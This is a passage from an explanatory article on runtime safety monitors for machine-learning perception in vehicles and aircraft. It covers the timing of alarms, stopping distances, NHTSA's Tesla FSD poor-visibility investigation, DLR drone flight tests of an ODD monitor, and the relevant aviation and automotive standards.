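The very small uncertainty of 0.0008 reflects only the sample size, so the method adds more for other sources of doubt, such as the quality of the data set. The amount added is a judgement, and with 2,440 cones it can easily matter more than the sample size.

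Other methods need even more judgements. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes one in which assessors rate every piece of evidence on two five-step scales, one for how acceptable the claim is and one for how sure they are. For every step of the argument, they also choose how to combine the evidence and estimate how much each piece matters if it is true and if it is false.

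For a monitor, the argument might combine 95% confidence from the snow test, 90% that the drives are representative and 95% that the car uses the same camera and threshold as the test. If these were independent probabilities, multiplying them would give 81%. But the first figure describes how rarely a bad monitor would pass the test, so treating it as a degree of belief takes a further assumption. The list of premises is probably more useful than the 81%, because an engineer can check each one.

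### The alarm has to come in time

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a car that fails to detect an object and whose monitor raises an alarm only later. If the delay is too long, even full braking cannot prevent the collision. A test that counts any alarm as a success, however late, would not reveal this problem.

The table shows the distances for a monitor that checks ten images a second and waits for five suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm. The five images, the driver's three seconds and the braking rates (8 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on snow) are illustrative assumptions.

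| Distance travelled | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Between two images | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| During five images | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| While the driver takes over (3 seconds) | 41.7 m | 83.3 m |
| Braking on a dry road | 12.1 m | 48.2 m |
| Braking on snow | 48.2 m | 192.9 m |

At 50 km/h on snow, a car that brakes by itself after the alarm needs about 55 metres to stop. If it waits for the driver to brake, it needs about 97. With a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the alarm is early enough only if the car brakes by itself. Waiting for five images reduces false alarms and adds only seven metres at this speed, while the driver's reaction adds about 42.

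A tester can treat each drive into snow as a trial and count it as a miss if the alarm comes too late for the planned response to work. The same monitor can then have different miss rates in cars with different planned responses.

The time available to respond depends on the condition. Dusk falls over many minutes, so a car can warn its driver early and find a place to stop. Low sun after a bend or a cloud of dust may leave no time for a handover. The car then has to respond by itself, and it is often best to slow down first. Going from 100 to 50 km/h cuts the braking distance on snow from 193 to 48 metres.

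Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify in advance what the system does immediately after an alert, how they will assess the alert and how they will fix its cause. A plan should also prevent the car from repeatedly turning automation off and on when fog drifts across the road, for instance by requiring clear images for some time before automation resumes.

### Tesla in poor visibility

Late alarms are central to the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 to examine whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which focuses on whether the system alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million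 vehicles, and this stage typically comes before a recall.

The nine known crashes are not enough to calculate a miss rate, which would also require the number of times FSD drove into glare, fog or dust and how often it warned the driver in time. NHTSA also reports that crashes may have been under-reported because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

Tesla began developing an update to its detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. This is weak evidence for the update, since those three crashes might still have happened and the other six would have been unchanged.

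In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data, what thresholds Tesla used, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses it counted. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce false alarms led to more misses. It requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but these totals would not show how many miles were driven in poor visibility.

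In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its sound, and whether Tesla tested the effect on safety. These changes matter because an alert that the driver doesn't notice does little more good than no alert.

Tesla's public statements make it harder to tell which conditions the system is intended for. NHTSA asked the company whether several of these statements are accurate, including a post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. By early December, neither a recall nor an end to the investigation had become public.

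### Flight tests with a drone

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor in flight. Their use case was an air taxi that must not land if people are on the landing pad. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of the people. They used a small neural network, YOLOv7-tiny, to look for the mannequins in images from a downward-facing camera.

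The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts up to 10 degrees and a marked area of the airfield. Torens and colleagues based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. The monitor checked the limits using position and motion sensors and a terrain map, so it did not depend on the network.

The drone recorded 6,993 images in twelve flights in October 2022. Some flights were deliberately outside the limits, for example at a height of 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587 images containing 684 objects to detect.

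| Images | Detections that were correct | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

The detector worked fairly well within these limits and often failed outside them, whereas the runway detector of Dario and colleagues was wrong almost as often inside its approach cone as outside it. But several of the DLR flights went far beyond the limits, so the test provides little evidence about performance at a height of 55 metres.

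Inside the ODD, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone could hover for a few seconds and check the scene many times, since the network processes up to 15 images a second. Repeated checks help only if the network's errors change from one image to the next. If it misses a person because of grey clothes on grey concrete, it may miss that person in every image.

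In the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. A second monitor measured the same four image properties as the OOD monitor in the runway experiment. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but edge detail was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. But this is statistically close to a single trial, because it covers one lens, one kind of blur and one flight. In the runway experiment, the four properties together were not enough to catch most images with mild frosted blur.

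The flights did not test a complete response. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and the fallback was a human pilot, who saw a warning light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds. Torens and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to automated decisions for future work. They also do not settle whether the network may resume after the aircraft returns to its ODD, or whether one departure should disable it for the rest of the flight.

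### What standards and regulators ask for

The most detailed requests for monitors come from the European aviation regulator EASA. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning is guidance, and Valentin and colleagues were still working from it in May 2026. Among the objectives that Torens and colleagues quote from it are these:

- Developers should write requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.
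- The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs lie within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed.
- It should also monitor whether its outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence.
- Users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it.
- If the remaining risk is too high, developers should add a separate layer of protection.

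EASA treats departures from the ODD and unfamiliar inputs as two things to monitor. Its definition of the ODD makes them less distinct, because it includes the distribution of operating conditions as well as their limits. An aircraft that flies at dusk far more often than its designers planned could therefore depart from the ODD without exceeding any single limit.

None of the quoted objectives sets a numerical miss rate or explicitly requires out-of-domain test data. A developer could hardly show that an input monitor works without testing it on some inputs beyond the limits, but the objectives do not specify how many or what kind.

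ISO 21448 is the main standard for cars on hazards from the limits of a working system, such as a detector that misses people. Cheng, Schuster and Burton write that it gives only a high-level method and leaves the construction of evidence open to interpretation. They cite the 2019 version, which ISO replaced with a full standard in 2022. The EU regulation mentioned earlier also covers driving at the boundaries of the ODD.

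ASTM F3269-21, an aviation standard for runtime monitors, describes how a monitor hands control from a complex function to a simpler one. According to Torens and colleagues, it sets no requirements for when or how to switch, because that depends on the system. Under standards like this, a manufacturer has to derive its own miss rate and time limit from the safety target for the whole vehicle, and persuade an assessor that both are strict enough.
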